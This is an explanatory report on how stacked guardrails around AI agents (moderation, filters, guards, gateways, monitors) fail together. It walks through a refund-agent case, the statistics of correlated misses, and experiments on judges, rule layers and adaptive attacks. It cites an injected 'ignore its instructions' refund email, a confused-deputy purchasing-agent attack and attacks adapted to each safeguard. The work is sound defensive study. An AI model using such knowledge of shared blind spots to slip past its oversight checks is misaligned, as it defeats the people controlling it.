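# How independently built guardrails fail when they are stacked around one AI agent

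## What a guardrail stack is and how a request passes through it

An AI agent is a large language model that works through a task by choosing and using tools, such as a database search or a payment function. The model itself only produces text. A surrounding program, the harness, sends it instructions and material, carries out any tool call in its reply, and returns the result for the next step, so the model never touches a bank account or a customer file directly. This loop repeats until an exit condition ends it. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists common exit conditions, including an error, a maximum number of turns and a reply that calls no tool. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* concludes that controls belong between the model's tool call and its execution, because nobody can guarantee in advance which tool calls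 the model will produce.

A guardrail is software outside the agent's reasoning that checks its inputs, outputs or actions and can allow, change, hold or stop them. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) uses the term in nearly the same way, for mechanisms that intervene while the agent runs, and excludes policy documents and after-the-fact audits. All the guardrails that act on one agent, whoever built them, form a guardrail stack, and each guardrail is a layer.

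Each layer returns a verdict, usually allow or block, but sometimes warn, redact, or send to a person for review. A rule layer applies fixed patterns or conditions, such as a list of forbidden words or a spending limit, and uses no model. A judge is a language model that decides whether an input, output or action is acceptable. Many products use a classifier, a model smaller than a judge that recognises one kind of content. Any of these layers can make two kinds of error. A miss is a case that the layer should have stopped but didn't, and a false refusal is a legitimate request or action that it stopped.

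### Why several parties add checks

The layers tend to come from different sources. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) notes that a company renting a closed model through its maker's service usually gets some filtering with it. Developers who run open models have to find their own filters in a young market, where François and colleagues found duplicate tools that often do not work together. A company may also add checks to comply with the law, for instance on copyright or user uploads, or to protect its reputation.

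Departments inside the company have their own demands. OpenAI's *Building Governed AI Agents* (2026) opens with teams that want to build, a legal department that wants to review, and a security department that wants to audit. Each can easily end up with its own tool. The model provider also has interests that differ from its customer's. According to its *Content filtering overview*, Microsoft filters content and separately monitors its hosted OpenAI models for use that might breach its product terms.

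An online shop might have a customer-service agent that reads emails and their attachments, looks up orders, and can issue refunds. Writers on agent security often use this kind of agent as an example, probably because it reads text from strangers and can move money. AWS warns that such an agent could refund more than the limit, or look up one customer's data while handling another's session. OpenAI gives the example of a message telling a refund agent to ignore its instructions and pay out $1,000.

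### The five usual kinds of layer

Provider moderation is the set of checks that the company serving the model runs on traffic through its own service. On Foundry, Microsoft's platform for hosted models and agents, classification models scan for risks such as violence, self-harm and attempts to override the agent's instructions. They can scan at four points: the user's input, the agent's proposed tool call, the tool's response and the final output. The two tool checks are still in preview and are available only for agents built in Microsoft's own agent service. A company that uses only the model and runs its own harness gets checks on just the user's input and the final output.

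The customer sets how severe content must be before the filter acts, but needs Microsoft's approval to switch the filters off for models Microsoft sells directly. If a prompt triggers the filter, the harness receives an error instead of an answer. If the answer triggers it, the harness receives a response with a content-filter label and, in most cases, no text. When a customer assigns a guardrail to an agent, it completely replaces the guardrail on the underlying model, so a configuration that appears to have two layers has only one.

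A third-party filter is a guardrail from a supplier other than the model provider. Check Point's *Guard API Endpoint* describes one such filter, Check Point AI Guardrails. The harness sends it the conversation as text over the internet, with each message labeled as coming from the developer, the user, the model or a tool. The service trusts the developer's instructions and does not screen them, but it treats tool results as untrusted. It returns a field named "flagged", which is either true or false, and a breakdown by detector if requested. It does not block anything itself, so the shop's own software has to act on the result. The shop chooses the detectors, their sensitivity and a mode. In Enforce mode, "flagged" reflects what the detectors found. In Detect mode, it is always false, so that the shop can watch how the filter performs before letting it affect requests.

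The agent's developers write a framework guard themselves, inside the harness or the development kit. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, one such kit, they attach functions to the user's input, the final output or a particular tool. A tool guard receives the call's arguments before the tool runs and the result afterwards. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, the guard can allow the call, reject it with a message, or raise an error that halts the run. Developers can also mark a tool as needing approval, so that the run pauses until a person accepts or rejects the call. The settings are part of the program, so whoever maintains the agent's code controls them.

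A gateway is a relay between the agent and its models or tools that can inspect and stop what passes through it. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway stands in front of remote tools. Its policy engine receives the name of the tool, the arguments of the call and verified facts about the user, and returns ALLOW or DENY. The rules are in Cedar, a language for authorisation policies, and an administrator maintains them outside the agent's code. Without a matching rule the answer is DENY, and a rule that forbids an action always beats one that permits it. The example in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* happens to be a refund tool: only a user named John may process refunds, of $500 or less. (The rule as AWS wrote it permits amounts below 500, so John's refund of exactly $500 would fail.)

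The fifth kind, the monitor, watches activity and raises alerts, often after the event. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) gives the example of Tetragon, which records process activity from inside the operating system's kernel. A monitor there can observe nearly everything the agent's processes do, but its records contain no message content and include activity from unrelated programs. The machine's administrator decides what to record. Other monitors watch the conversation. Microsoft offers Defender for Cloud to detect attacks and Purview to audit prompts and responses, alongside its Foundry filters. A tool that only watches is not a guardrail under Koch's definition, but Microsoft presents the three products as a combined answer to the same risks.

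These are positions in the system more than separate products. Apache APISIX, an open-source gateway, can call the Check Point filter on each request, and a setting in APISIX determines whether a flagged request is blocked or only logged. The check therefore depends on two settings in two suppliers' consoles, and the gateway blocks nothing while the filter is in Detect mode. LangChain, which makes a popular agent framework, offers a guard that calls Microsoft's content-safety service. LangChain warns in its documentation that the same text may be evaluated at both the agent's boundary and the model's.

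### One refund request, layer by layer

A customer writes that a coffee grinder arrived cracked, asks for a $180 refund, and attaches the receipt as a PDF. The shop rents its model from Microsoft, runs its own harness with the OpenAI kit, and has all five layers switched on. The agent works under John's login. The harness extracts the PDF's text and puts it into a prompt with the email and the shop's instructions.

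Provider moderation comes first. As the prompt goes to the model, the provider's classifiers check it for the kinds of content on Microsoft's list. They can check for hidden instructions in the receipt, although Microsoft's detector for these requires the harness to embed and format the document in a particular way. They do not check whether the order exists. The classifiers find nothing, and the model outputs a request for the order record. The harness fetches the record and calls the model again, and the model returns a tool call to refund $180. Provider moderation scans that reply as output but does not examine the tool call as an action, because the shop runs its own harness.

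The third-party filter runs next. Check Point recommends calling it at every step of an agent's work, after the model has answered but before the answer goes anywhere. The filter therefore screened the email one step earlier, when the model asked for the order record. Now it screens that record and the proposed refund, with the email as context, and returns "flagged: false".

The framework guard runs just before the harness runs the refund tool. The shop's developers wrote it to compare the amount in the call with the price on the order. It gets the order number and the amount, 180, looks up the price and allows the call without reading the email.

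The request reaches the gateway as a tool name, an amount and John's verified identity. John may issue refunds and 180 is below the limit of 500, so the gateway returns ALLOW and the payment goes out. If the monitor is like Tetragon, it records that the harness process opened a network connection at that moment, but not the amount of the refund.

Each layer may also write a decision record, which is a log entry of what it checked and decided. None of the five layers had all the information about the case. The filter had the conversation and the gateway had the verified identity, but neither had both.

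### Series and parallel, content and authorisation

The refund went through its checks in series, and any layer before the monitor could have stopped it. Checks can also run in parallel, which reduces waiting time. In OpenAI's diagram, model-based classifiers, a moderation service and simple rules such as length limits each check the user's message, and the results combine into a single flag that marks the message as safe or unsafe.

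The Agents SDK uses "parallel" for a riskier arrangement, its default, in which an input guard runs alongside the agent itself. The model may therefore have used tools by the time the guard flags the request, and a refund agent could already have sent the money. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends the blocking mode, in which the agent waits for the guard, wherever starting the agent is too costly or too risky. Serial checks are complicated by the fact that a layer that alters the text changes what the next layer receives, as Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) note in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*

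Checks also differ in what they examine. A content check examines whether text or data looks harmful, manipulative or confidential, while an authorisation check determines whether the user may take the requested action. If a polite email asks for a refund on someone else's order, a content check will find nothing wrong with the wording, and only a check of who is asking, and for which order, can stop the refund. A request with a forged receipt for $180 would pass authorisation, because John is allowed to refund that amount, so a content check would have to catch it.

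AWS distinguishes between data from a signed login token, which the model cannot alter, and arguments that the model writes into the tool call. An authorisation rule can use both, but it can only keep the arguments within bounds. For example, a refund amount is an argument, so the gateway can keep it under $500 but cannot check whether the shop owes the customer $180.

Neglecting authorisation can lead to what computer security has long called the "confused deputy" problem, in which someone with few permissions gets a trusted program with many permissions to act for them. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six national cyber agencies from five countries describe this happening to a purchasing agent. An attacker uses the agent's excessive privileges to alter contracts and approve payments, and the logs look legitimate because the company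 trusts the agent's identity. OpenAI tells developers to combine guardrails with robust authentication, authorisation and access controls.

### The case for layering

The simplest argument for several layers is that they handle different risks, so none can replace the others. Koch holds that a check at the moment of action works well when software can observe the event beforehand and the rule is clear-cut. In Koch's example of a purchasing agent, a list of approved vendors and a rule that purchases above €5,000 need human approval both meet these conditions. Koch leaves the requirement to rank suppliers fairly, which doesn't meet them, to design, audits and human review. The shop's refund limit suits a gateway because it is also clear-cut and can be checked beforehand. Spotting a manipulative email requires something that can interpret language, and noticing that one address has claimed six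 broken grinders since March may require a monitor.

There is also an argument about numbers, which applies even when two layers guard against the same thing. A dangerous action gets past the stack only if every layer misses it. The share of cases that should be stopped and that every layer misses is the joint miss rate. If the layers' errors are unrelated, it is the product of the individual miss rates:

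joint miss rate = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) gives the example of a rule layer that misses 13.4% of dangerous agent actions and a judge that misses 10.5%. Multiplying these rates gives a combined miss rate of about 1.4%, and a third layer that misses one case in ten would bring that down to 0.14%. A few cheap, mediocre checks could therefore catch as much as one excellent check that nobody knows how to build. This all assumes that the layers' errors are unrelated, which may not be true.

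A weaker version of the argument does not need that condition. As Alotaibi and Ahmed observe, a second layer reduces what gets through whenever it blocks anything that the first admits. Related errors shrink the gain without wiping it out. (The price is that a legitimate refund now has to satisfy every layer, and any one of them can refuse it.)

Many sources recommend layering guardrails. OpenAI advises it on the ground that a single guardrail is unlikely to give enough protection and that several specialised ones make an agent more resilient. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite Verma and colleagues (2025) as recommending stacks explicitly because the mistakes of different defences are likely to be uncorrelated. OpenAI and AWS both sell parts of such stacks, so their recommendations deserve slightly less weight. The six agencies have no products to sell, and they too list defence in depth, the practice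 of placing several independent barriers in an attacker's way, among the proven principles that organisations should carry over to AI. But they list it alongside access management, continuous monitoring and incident response, so they are recommending varied protection across a whole system, and their advice is weak evidence that four content filters are much better than one.

Even when every layer works as its supplier describes, a stack can fail in these ways:

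- The layers miss the same cases.
- Some actions take effect without crossing any layer.
- Layers check different versions of the same content.
- Verdicts conflict, and false refusals build up.
- A layer stops working and nobody notices.
- Logs and alerts multiply, and each supplier adds exposure.
- The number of layers creates confidence that no test of the assembled stack, with all its layers running together, has earned.

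## Why the miss rates of stacked guardrails do not simply multiply

Multiplying miss rates gives the correct combined rate only if a miss by one layer doesn't change the chance that the next layer will miss too. Yang had two judges, Anthropic's Claude Haiku and Claude Opus, separately assess the same 560 agent actions that a guardrail should have blocked. Actions sent to a person for review counted as caught. Each judge missed 59 actions, or 10.5%. If their misses had been independent, both judges would have missed about six of the same actions, or 1.1%. They both missed 29, or 5.2%, nearly five times as many.

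### The formula for two layers

If a layer scores 1 for each case it misses and 0 for each case it catches, its average score is its miss rate, p₁ for one layer and p₂ for the other. The product of the two layers' scores on a case is 1 if both miss it and 0 otherwise, so the average of these products is the joint miss rate.

If the misses have no association, the joint miss rate equals p₁p₂. The amount by which it differs from p₁p₂ is the covariance of the two scores. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviations of the scores, √(p₁(1−p₁)) and √(p₂(1−p₂)), gives the error correlation, φ, which is 0 for no association and 1 for identical misses. Rearranging gives:

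joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

The first term is the multiplication rule, and the second corrects for misses that coincide. For the two judges, the joint miss rate exceeds the product by 0.0518 − 0.0111 = 0.0407. The square root is 0.0943, so φ is 0.0407 / 0.0943, or about 0.43.

A correlation of φ = 0.43 raises the joint miss rate further above the product of the individual rates, in relative terms, when the layers are better. When two layers have the same miss rate p, the chance that one misses a case the other has already missed is p + φ(1−p). For the judges this is 49%, against the 10.5% we would expect if their misses were independent. If both miss rates fell to 1% and φ stayed at 0.43, multiplying them would give a joint miss rate of 0.01%, but the formula gives 0.44%, which is 44 times higher.

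Whatever the correlation between two layers, their joint miss rate is at most the smaller of their individual miss rates, p₁ and p₂, because a case that either layer catches is not a joint miss. It is at least p₁ + p₂ − 1, or zero if that is negative. For example, if two layers miss 60% and 70% of some unfamiliar kind of case, they catch at most 40% + 30% = 70% of those cases between them, so at least 30% get past both.

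The upper limit also keeps φ below 1 whenever the miss rates differ. A layer that misses 5% of cases can't have exactly the same misses as one that misses 20%. The most they can overlap is for the 5% to lie wholly inside the 20%. In that situation, with p₁ as the smaller rate, φ reaches its maximum:

maximum φ = √(p₁(1−p₂) / (p₂(1−p₁)))

For two layers with miss rates of 5% and 20%, φ can be at most 0.46. At that maximum, the weaker layer catches nothing that the stronger one misses, yet φ is barely higher than it is for the two judges. Yang therefore reports φ both as a raw figure and as a share of its maximum.

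With three or more layers, knowing φ for every pair isn't enough to determine the miss rate of the whole stack. Suppose each layer misses 10% and each pair jointly misses 1%, exactly as multiplication predicts. All three layers together could still miss between 0% and 1%, while multiplication predicts 0.1%.

### Multiplication-equivalent layers

To get a single number for a stack of any size, Yang asks how many independent layers would produce the joint miss rate observed. Independent layers that each miss a share g of cases would jointly miss g × g × …, with one factor per layer. Solving for the number of factors gives:

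multiplication-equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and g is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates (for two layers, the square root of their product). For the two judges, g is 0.105, and the calculation is −2.96 / −2.25 = 1.32. Together, the two judges therefore miss about as often as 1.3 independent judges would. The estimate is based on only 29 joint misses, but its 95% interval of 1.16 to 1.49 is well below two. The result for a rule layer paired with the Opus judge was about two, so multiplying miss rates is sometimes accurate.

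The scale has an awkward lower end. If two layers with equal miss rates overlap completely, the result is 1, as it should be. If the miss rates differ, the lowest possible value, or floor, is higher:

floor = ln(smallest miss rate) / ln(g)

Layers that miss 5% and 20% have a g of 10% and a floor of 1.30. For the two judges, a result of 1.3 means that the second contributes something, but for this pair it would mean that the weaker layer adds nothing. Yang gives a more extreme example, a list of 50 forbidden patterns that misses 85.7% of dangerous actions. Pairing it with any of the judges gives a floor of at least 1.83, so the list would look almost independent even if it caught nothing the judge missed. One remedy is to rescale the result as (value − floor) / (number of layers − floor), which runs from 0 for complete overlap to 1 for independence. The two judges score 0.32.

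The number of multiplication-equivalent layers also doesn't reflect how accurate each layer is. Two layers that each miss 2% of cases, with a φ of 0.5, jointly miss about 1% and count as fewer than 1.2 layers. Most companies would do better with that stack than with two unrelated layers that each miss 20%, which jointly miss 4% but count as two full layers.

### Hard cases are enough to make misses coincide

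Layers whose misses coincide may share training data, an underlying model or something else, but misses also coincide when the layers have nothing like this in common. The argument comes from work on N-version programming, in which several teams separately write the same program, and a computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. This is meant to work because the teams will hopefully make different mistakes.

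Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, considered all the programs that programmers might write for a task. A share θ of these programs fails on any given input, and θ can vary between inputs. If someone picks two programs at random, the chance that both fail on that input is θ². The chance of a joint failure over all inputs is therefore the average of θ², whereas the multiplication rule uses the square of the average θ. The difference is the variance of θ, which is zero only if every input is equally hard.

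Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two similar coins. Each coin lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. Someone picks a condition at random and tosses both coins under it. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so multiplying would give a 0.25 chance of two tails, but the actual chance is 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26. The coins don't affect each other, so the extra 0.01 comes entirely from the shared condition.

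With guardrails the excess can be much larger. Suppose that two layers have unrelated errors on any given case, and that each misses 1% of easy cases and 91% of hard ones. If a tenth of cases are hard, then:

- each layer misses 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.91 = 10% of cases
- both layers miss 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.91² = 8.3% of cases

When two guardrails each miss 10% of cases, multiplying their miss rates predicts that both will miss 1%. In this example their misses are strongly correlated (φ = 0.81), so both miss about 8.3% of cases, and the pair protects only as well as 1.08 independent layers. Adding more layers of the same kind hardly helps. Ten of them would still jointly miss 3.9% of cases, whereas multiplying predicts one in ten billion.

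Guardrails with high average reliability can still fail together if some inputs are much harder than others. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's invented examples, about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and the average program fails on two inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five versions would fail on fewer than one input in a billion, but with this spread of difficulty it takes seventeen versions. They had to invent the spread because almost nobody had measured one. They also found that adding versions can make a majority vote less reliable if there are inputs on which most programs fail. A guardrail stack avoids this problem because one block is enough to stop an action, so an extra layer cannot raise the joint miss rate as long as the layers don't change each other's inputs.

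The model applies to averages over the programs that people might have written, and two particular programs may happen to fail on entirely different inputs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, showed that using a different development method for each version can make this more likely, because an input that is hard for one method may be easy for another. The correction to the multiplication rule is then the covariance between an input's difficulty for one method and its difficulty for the other, which can be zero or negative.

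If the tenth of cases that is hard for each of the same two layers is instead easy for the other, each layer still misses 10%, but together they miss only 0.8 × 0.01² + 2 × 0.1 × 0.91 × 0.01 = 0.19%, well below the 1% that multiplication predicts. This is probably too much to hope for. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* treats non-negative covariance as the likely case, though it adds that shared difficulty of the Eckhardt and Lee kind is then the worst case. The model supports choosing a second layer that works differently from the first and has difficulty with different cases.

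A high φ alone is therefore not enough to identify its cause. Yang estimated that hard cases account for 32% to 62% of the judges' overlap, depending on how he scored difficulty and counted misses.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

The best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Working separately from the same specification, 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The sets differed so that the tests would not filter out shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with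 those of a carefully checked reference program.

Six of the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number of inputs with shared failures would have been 127, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software-engineering blog Shape of Code. Knight and Leveson's test statistic for independence was 100.51, and any value above 2.33 was enough to reject independence.

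The shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, but rounding makes this fail in borderline cases. More than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different ways. That oversight made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and all 37 failures were among the 231. Counting only the failures from this mistake, φ is 0.40 despite the complete overlap, because that is the highest value φ can reach when the two failure counts differ this much.

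The difficulty of particular parts of the problem might explain the pattern. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts had given them the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar. Attending the same university doesn't explain it, because all the shared faults in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped invent N-version programming, and three of his former students criticized the experiment. They argued that its programs came from a casual classroom process with too little testing, and that a rigorous method would have removed most of the faults. They also pointed to their own experiment at UCLA, in which identical faults were rare.

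Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that the UCLA group had counted identical faults without testing whether failures coincided. Different faults can make programs fail on the same input, so counting identical faults can't show whether programs fail independently. They added that their programs failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average, a lower rate than any the UCLA group had published. Their reply is one side's account of a bitter argument, but it cites a result that is hard to dismiss. A NASA-led team that included one of the critics, John Kelly, also rejected independence, using 20 programs from four universities and a method close to UCLA's. The critics may still have been right that a stricter process reduces shared failures, since nobody had tested that in a controlled experiment at the time.

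Knight and Leveson concluded only that independence did not hold for this one small program of at most about a thousand lines. They did not know whether the result would extend to other programs, and they did not conclude that N-version programming is useless.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. The agents wrote 69 programs from the original specification, using 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, there were 429 joint failures, where at least two programs failed on the same input, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Shape of Code counted joint failures separately for each language and found 424 to 426 in each. Almost the same inputs must therefore have made at least two programs fail in every language,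 as the difficulty model would predict. Ron and colleagues trace many of these failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Guardrails may have a similar weakness if their suppliers all work from the same vague definition of harm, but neither experiment tested that.

### What a correlated layer still adds

Voting among the AI-written programs worked quite well even though their failures were correlated. Ron and colleagues formed every group of three from the 48 programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 11,844 of the 17,296 groups never failed. If the programs had failed independently, the average for a group would have been below one. This fits *Modelling software design diversity*, in which Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) reviewed the older work and found clear evidence that several versions are more reliable than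 one, but no agreement on how much more.

Adding a second guardrail lowers the miss rate from p₁ to the joint miss rate, and the benefit is the difference between the two. One of the two Claude judges missed 59 dangerous actions on its own, and the other caught 30 of them. If their errors had been independent, it would have caught about 53. In the example with hard and easy cases, a second layer lowers the miss rate only from 10% to 8.3%, a much smaller benefit that might not justify the cost and the extra false refusals.

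### Three questions that one correlation cannot answer

People often use φ to describe how much two guardrails overlap, but Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that "overlap" can mean different things. They separate three questions:

- **Are the layers vulnerable to the same harmful aims?** A tester pursues each aim, such as a refund on someone else's order, against each layer alone and can reword the request to suit that layer.
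- **Do the layers miss the same input?** A tester gives every layer exactly the same messages or actions.
- **What gets through the assembled stack?** A tester runs all the layers together, in their deployed order.

The formula for the joint miss rate applies to layers that check the same input. Yang's φ of 0.43 describes such layers on a fixed set of actions that nobody had adapted to the judges.

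Two layers can be vulnerable to exactly the same harmful aims and still never miss the same message. Suppose a tester tries 100 harmful aims and gets the same 60 past both a rule layer and a judge. Counted by aim, φ is 1. But the judge may block every wording that passes the rule layer, and the rule layer may block every wording that passes the judge. Conversely, two layers may miss the same messages in a test set, yet a persistent person may find new wordings that get many more aims past one than past the other. This distinction is easy to lose. Alotaibi and Ahmed admit that an earlier version of their work measured shared aims but described defences that failed on the same inputs.

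Neither result determines what the assembled stack lets through, because an attacker needs a single message that passes both layers. Such a message might exist for all 60 shared aims or for none. The stack can also do worse than separate tests suggest, because a layer that edits a message changes what the next layer receives. In one of Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, a six-layer stack let through 57% of harmful aims, compared with the 47% predicted from the layers' separate results.

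The stack's overall miss rate doesn't show how much each layer contributes, either. A stack that lets through 2% of harmful requests may have seven layers that catch what the others miss, or one very good layer and six that do almost nothing.

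## How often different guardrails miss the same cases

In Yang's 2026 tests on a fixed set of agent actions, judges from different companies missed many of the same dangerous actions, while a rule layer and a judge mostly missed different ones. Alotaibi and Ahmed got a worse result with software that adapted to each of seven safeguards. No pair they assembled let through less than its stronger member did alone. Older measurements of antivirus and network products fall between these results.

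### One rule layer and four judges

Yang had every layer assess the same 1,119 agent actions, each with a label of allow, warn or block. Misses can occur only on the 560 block actions. The actions come from three sets:

- 300 actions that also served to tune the rules
- 630 actions that the rules' developers wrote later (when one of these exposed a gap, they added a rule and kept the action in the set)
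- 189 actions involving cloud accounts, databases, software packages and similar systems, which the standard rules do not target

A language model helped write the third set, and an independent person relabelled the actions without seeing the original labels. Yang dropped every action whose two labels differed, so the remaining actions are probably clearer than those a real guardrail would have to check.

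The rule layer consisted of 174 text patterns from AgentTrust, a guardrail system that Yang also developed. The four judges were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and three Anthropic models, Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. They saw the proposed action and its parameters, but not the human-written description of each case. In 126 of the 560 dangerous cases, that description contained a word that revealed the answer.

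The figures below use Yang's STRICT scoring, which counts an action as missed if a layer only sends it to a person for review. Under this scoring, Haiku and Opus miss the same 35 actions, compared with 29 if review counts as a catch.

| Layers | Dangerous actions that all of them missed (of 560) | Multiplication-equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|
| Any two judges | 27 to 53 | 1.22 to 1.44 |
| The three Claude judges | 32 | 1.46 |
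| All four judges | 19 | 1.65 |
| Rule layer and one judge | 7 to 14 | 1.86 to 2.09 |
| Rule layer and all four judges | 2 | 2.77 |

Fewer actions got past the rule layer paired with any one judge than got past all four judges together. The correlation (φ) between two judges ranged from 0.33 to 0.60 across the six pairs, with a median of 0.43, and was statistically significant for every pair. Between the rule layer and a judge, it ranged from −0.03 to 0.05 across the four pairs and was not significant for any of them.

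Opus and Sonnet overlapped most. Opus missed 61 dangerous actions, and Sonnet missed 53 of those, so adding Sonnet to Opus would have caught only eight more. The figure for all five layers is much less certain than the others because it is based on only two actions that all five missed.

### Judges from different vendors

An obvious remedy for shared misses is to use a second judge from a different company, which may help slightly. Pairs of GPT-5.5 and a Claude judge were equivalent to 1.34 to 1.44 layers, compared with 1.22 to 1.32 for all-Claude pairs. But Yang had no record of the date, exact version or settings used for the GPT-5.5 verdicts, so the difference may come from how those verdicts were collected.

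To check, Yang added a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek and recorded which model answered every request. This judge covered only the second and third sets of actions. Its pairs with the other four judges were worth 1.26 to 1.34 layers, about the same as two Claude models. Its pair with GPT-5.5 scored 1.26, even though the two models come from different companies and Yang collected their data separately. Yang therefore reports no advantage from mixing vendors where there are good records of which model answered. Paired with the rule layer instead, the DeepSeek judge scored 1.83.

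All of these judges are general-purpose chat models that used the same prompt template. Many third-party filters are instead specialised classifiers, each with its own training data and definition of harm. Yang did not test any classifiers of this kind, so the result may not extend to them.

The overlap between judges was more stable than their individual miss rates. In the main experiment, Yang requested Claude Opus 5, but the older Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of those, only the field naming the model behind each response showed the switch. Yang also ran the three Claude judges with fixed versions. Sonnet 4.6 missed 31 dangerous actions in that run, while the newer Sonnet 5 had missed 107 in the main experiment. Pairs of judges were still worth 1.20 to 1.37 layers, and the rule layer paired with a judge was worth 1.88 to 2.18.

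### The rule layer on unfamiliar actions

The rule layer missed about 6% of the dangerous actions in each of the first two sets. In the cloud set it missed 46 of 87, or 52.9%. Those actions involved systems that its patterns did not cover, though nobody had designed them to get past it. The 6% figures also make the layer look better than it is, because the developers had tuned the rules on the first set and patched them using the second.

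A rule layer that misses 53% of dangerous actions lets through about half of what the judge misses, even if their misses are unrelated. In Yang's comparisons, a rule layer with a judge did significantly better than two judges in all 12 on the second set, but did better in only one of 12 on the cloud set. A company whose agent works mostly with cloud accounts might have done just as well with a second judge instead of the rule layer, at least until someone wrote cloud rules.

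The evidence for independence is also weaker on that set. The pairs with the rule layer scored 1.75 to 2.05, but even complete overlap would have given them 1.54 to 1.73. The set has only 87 dangerous actions, too few for Yang to reliably distinguish these pairs from the pairs of judges.

Yang's own project produced all three sets, so Yang also tried one from another team. Yang ran the rule layer and the three Claude judges on 598 Bash command-line snippets from RedCode-Exec, a public collection of risky code. A platform filter stopped Haiku's responses on 40 snippets, which left 558 with a verdict from every judge. Every layer missed most of these. The rule layer missed 431, and each judge missed between 336 and 407.

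On the scale where 0 means complete overlap and 1 means independence, the pairs of a rule layer and a judge scored 0.43 to 0.49, down from 0.86 to 1.10 on Yang's own data. The pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19, so a judge still overlapped less with the rule layer than with another judge, but the difference was smaller than on Yang's data. Most of the drop seems to come from some snippets being hard for both guardrails. After Yang adjusted for how hard each snippet was, two of the three pairs with the rule layer showed no detectable association, but the pair with Opus still did.

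Yang does not claim that rules and judges fail independently, even on the original 560 actions. Finding no correlation in a limited sample is weaker evidence than showing that any correlation must be small. Before collecting the new verdicts, Yang set a test for the stronger claim. The data had to show that the rule layer's odds of missing an action differ by less than a factor of two between actions the judge misses and actions it catches.

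No pair passed. When review counted as a catch, three of the four pairs had too few joint misses to pass even if the two odds had been equal. Yang had also set a looser test, which required φ to be below 0.30. All four pairs with the rule layer passed it, but so did the pair of GPT-5.5 and Sonnet, whose misses clearly coincided, so Yang discarded the looser test.

### Seven safeguards under adaptive testing

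Alotaibi and Ahmed studied chat models without tools. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B and then around Llama-2-7b-chat, two small open models from 2023:

- a filter for text that the model finds improbable
- a simple statistical check for unusual text, which uses no model
- a guard model, which is a separate classifier for harmful requests and answers
- two probes, which read the chat model's internal activity at different depths
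- an added instruction that encourages the model to refuse
- an aggregator, which gives the model several altered copies of a message and returns an answer of the majority type

The two text checks and the probes were set to block about 1% of ordinary instructions. A program then attacked each safeguard with 100 harmful goals, adapting its messages to that safeguard, and repeated this three times. Against Vicuna with no safeguards, it succeeded in 74% of attempts. With five of the seven safeguards, the success rate stayed between 72% and 75%. The aggregator lowered it to 65%, and the guard model lowered it to 3%.

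#### The comparison with no safeguard

Alotaibi and Ahmed compared the three runs against undefended Vicuna with each other to measure how closely results match without any safeguard. The correlation between runs averaged 0.62 and ranged from 0.56 to 0.66. A correlation between two safeguards is evidence about the safeguards only if it exceeds that level.

No pair of safeguards clearly exceeded the baseline correlation (φ) of 0.62. The 15 pairs that did not include the guard model had correlations of 0.49 to 0.65. Five were above the baseline, but by at most 0.026, much less than the variation between the undefended runs. Without the baseline, a φ of 0.6 would have looked like strong evidence that two safeguards shared a weakness.

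Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude only that their experiment gives no basis for attributing the shared failures to particular combinations of safeguards. They do not conclude that the safeguards are independent, since the correlations between them are far above zero. The six pairs that did include the guard model had correlations of 0.01 to 0.11, but these are hard to interpret because the guard model blocked almost everything and left few misses to compare.

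#### How much difficulty explains

Alotaibi and Ahmed also measured how easy each aim was by its success rate against the undefended model. When they controlled for this, the average correlation among the 15 pairs on Vicuna fell from 0.585 to 0.171, so difficulty explained 71% of the association.

On Llama 2, difficulty explained only 34%, as the average fell from 0.285 to 0.187. Llama 2 refuses much more readily, and without safeguards the program succeeded against it in only about 15% of attempts. With so few successes, the correlation between undefended runs varied too widely, from 0.17 to 0.50, to serve as a baseline for judging pairs. The share due to difficulty evidently depends on the model and the test. Yang's estimates for judges were no more stable.

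#### A perfect correlation between two idle filters

Alotaibi and Ahmed gave all seven safeguards the same 800 messages from their tests on Vicuna. The results of the improbable-text filter and one of the probes had a correlation of exactly 1. Neither had blocked any messages, so their results also matched those of the undefended model.

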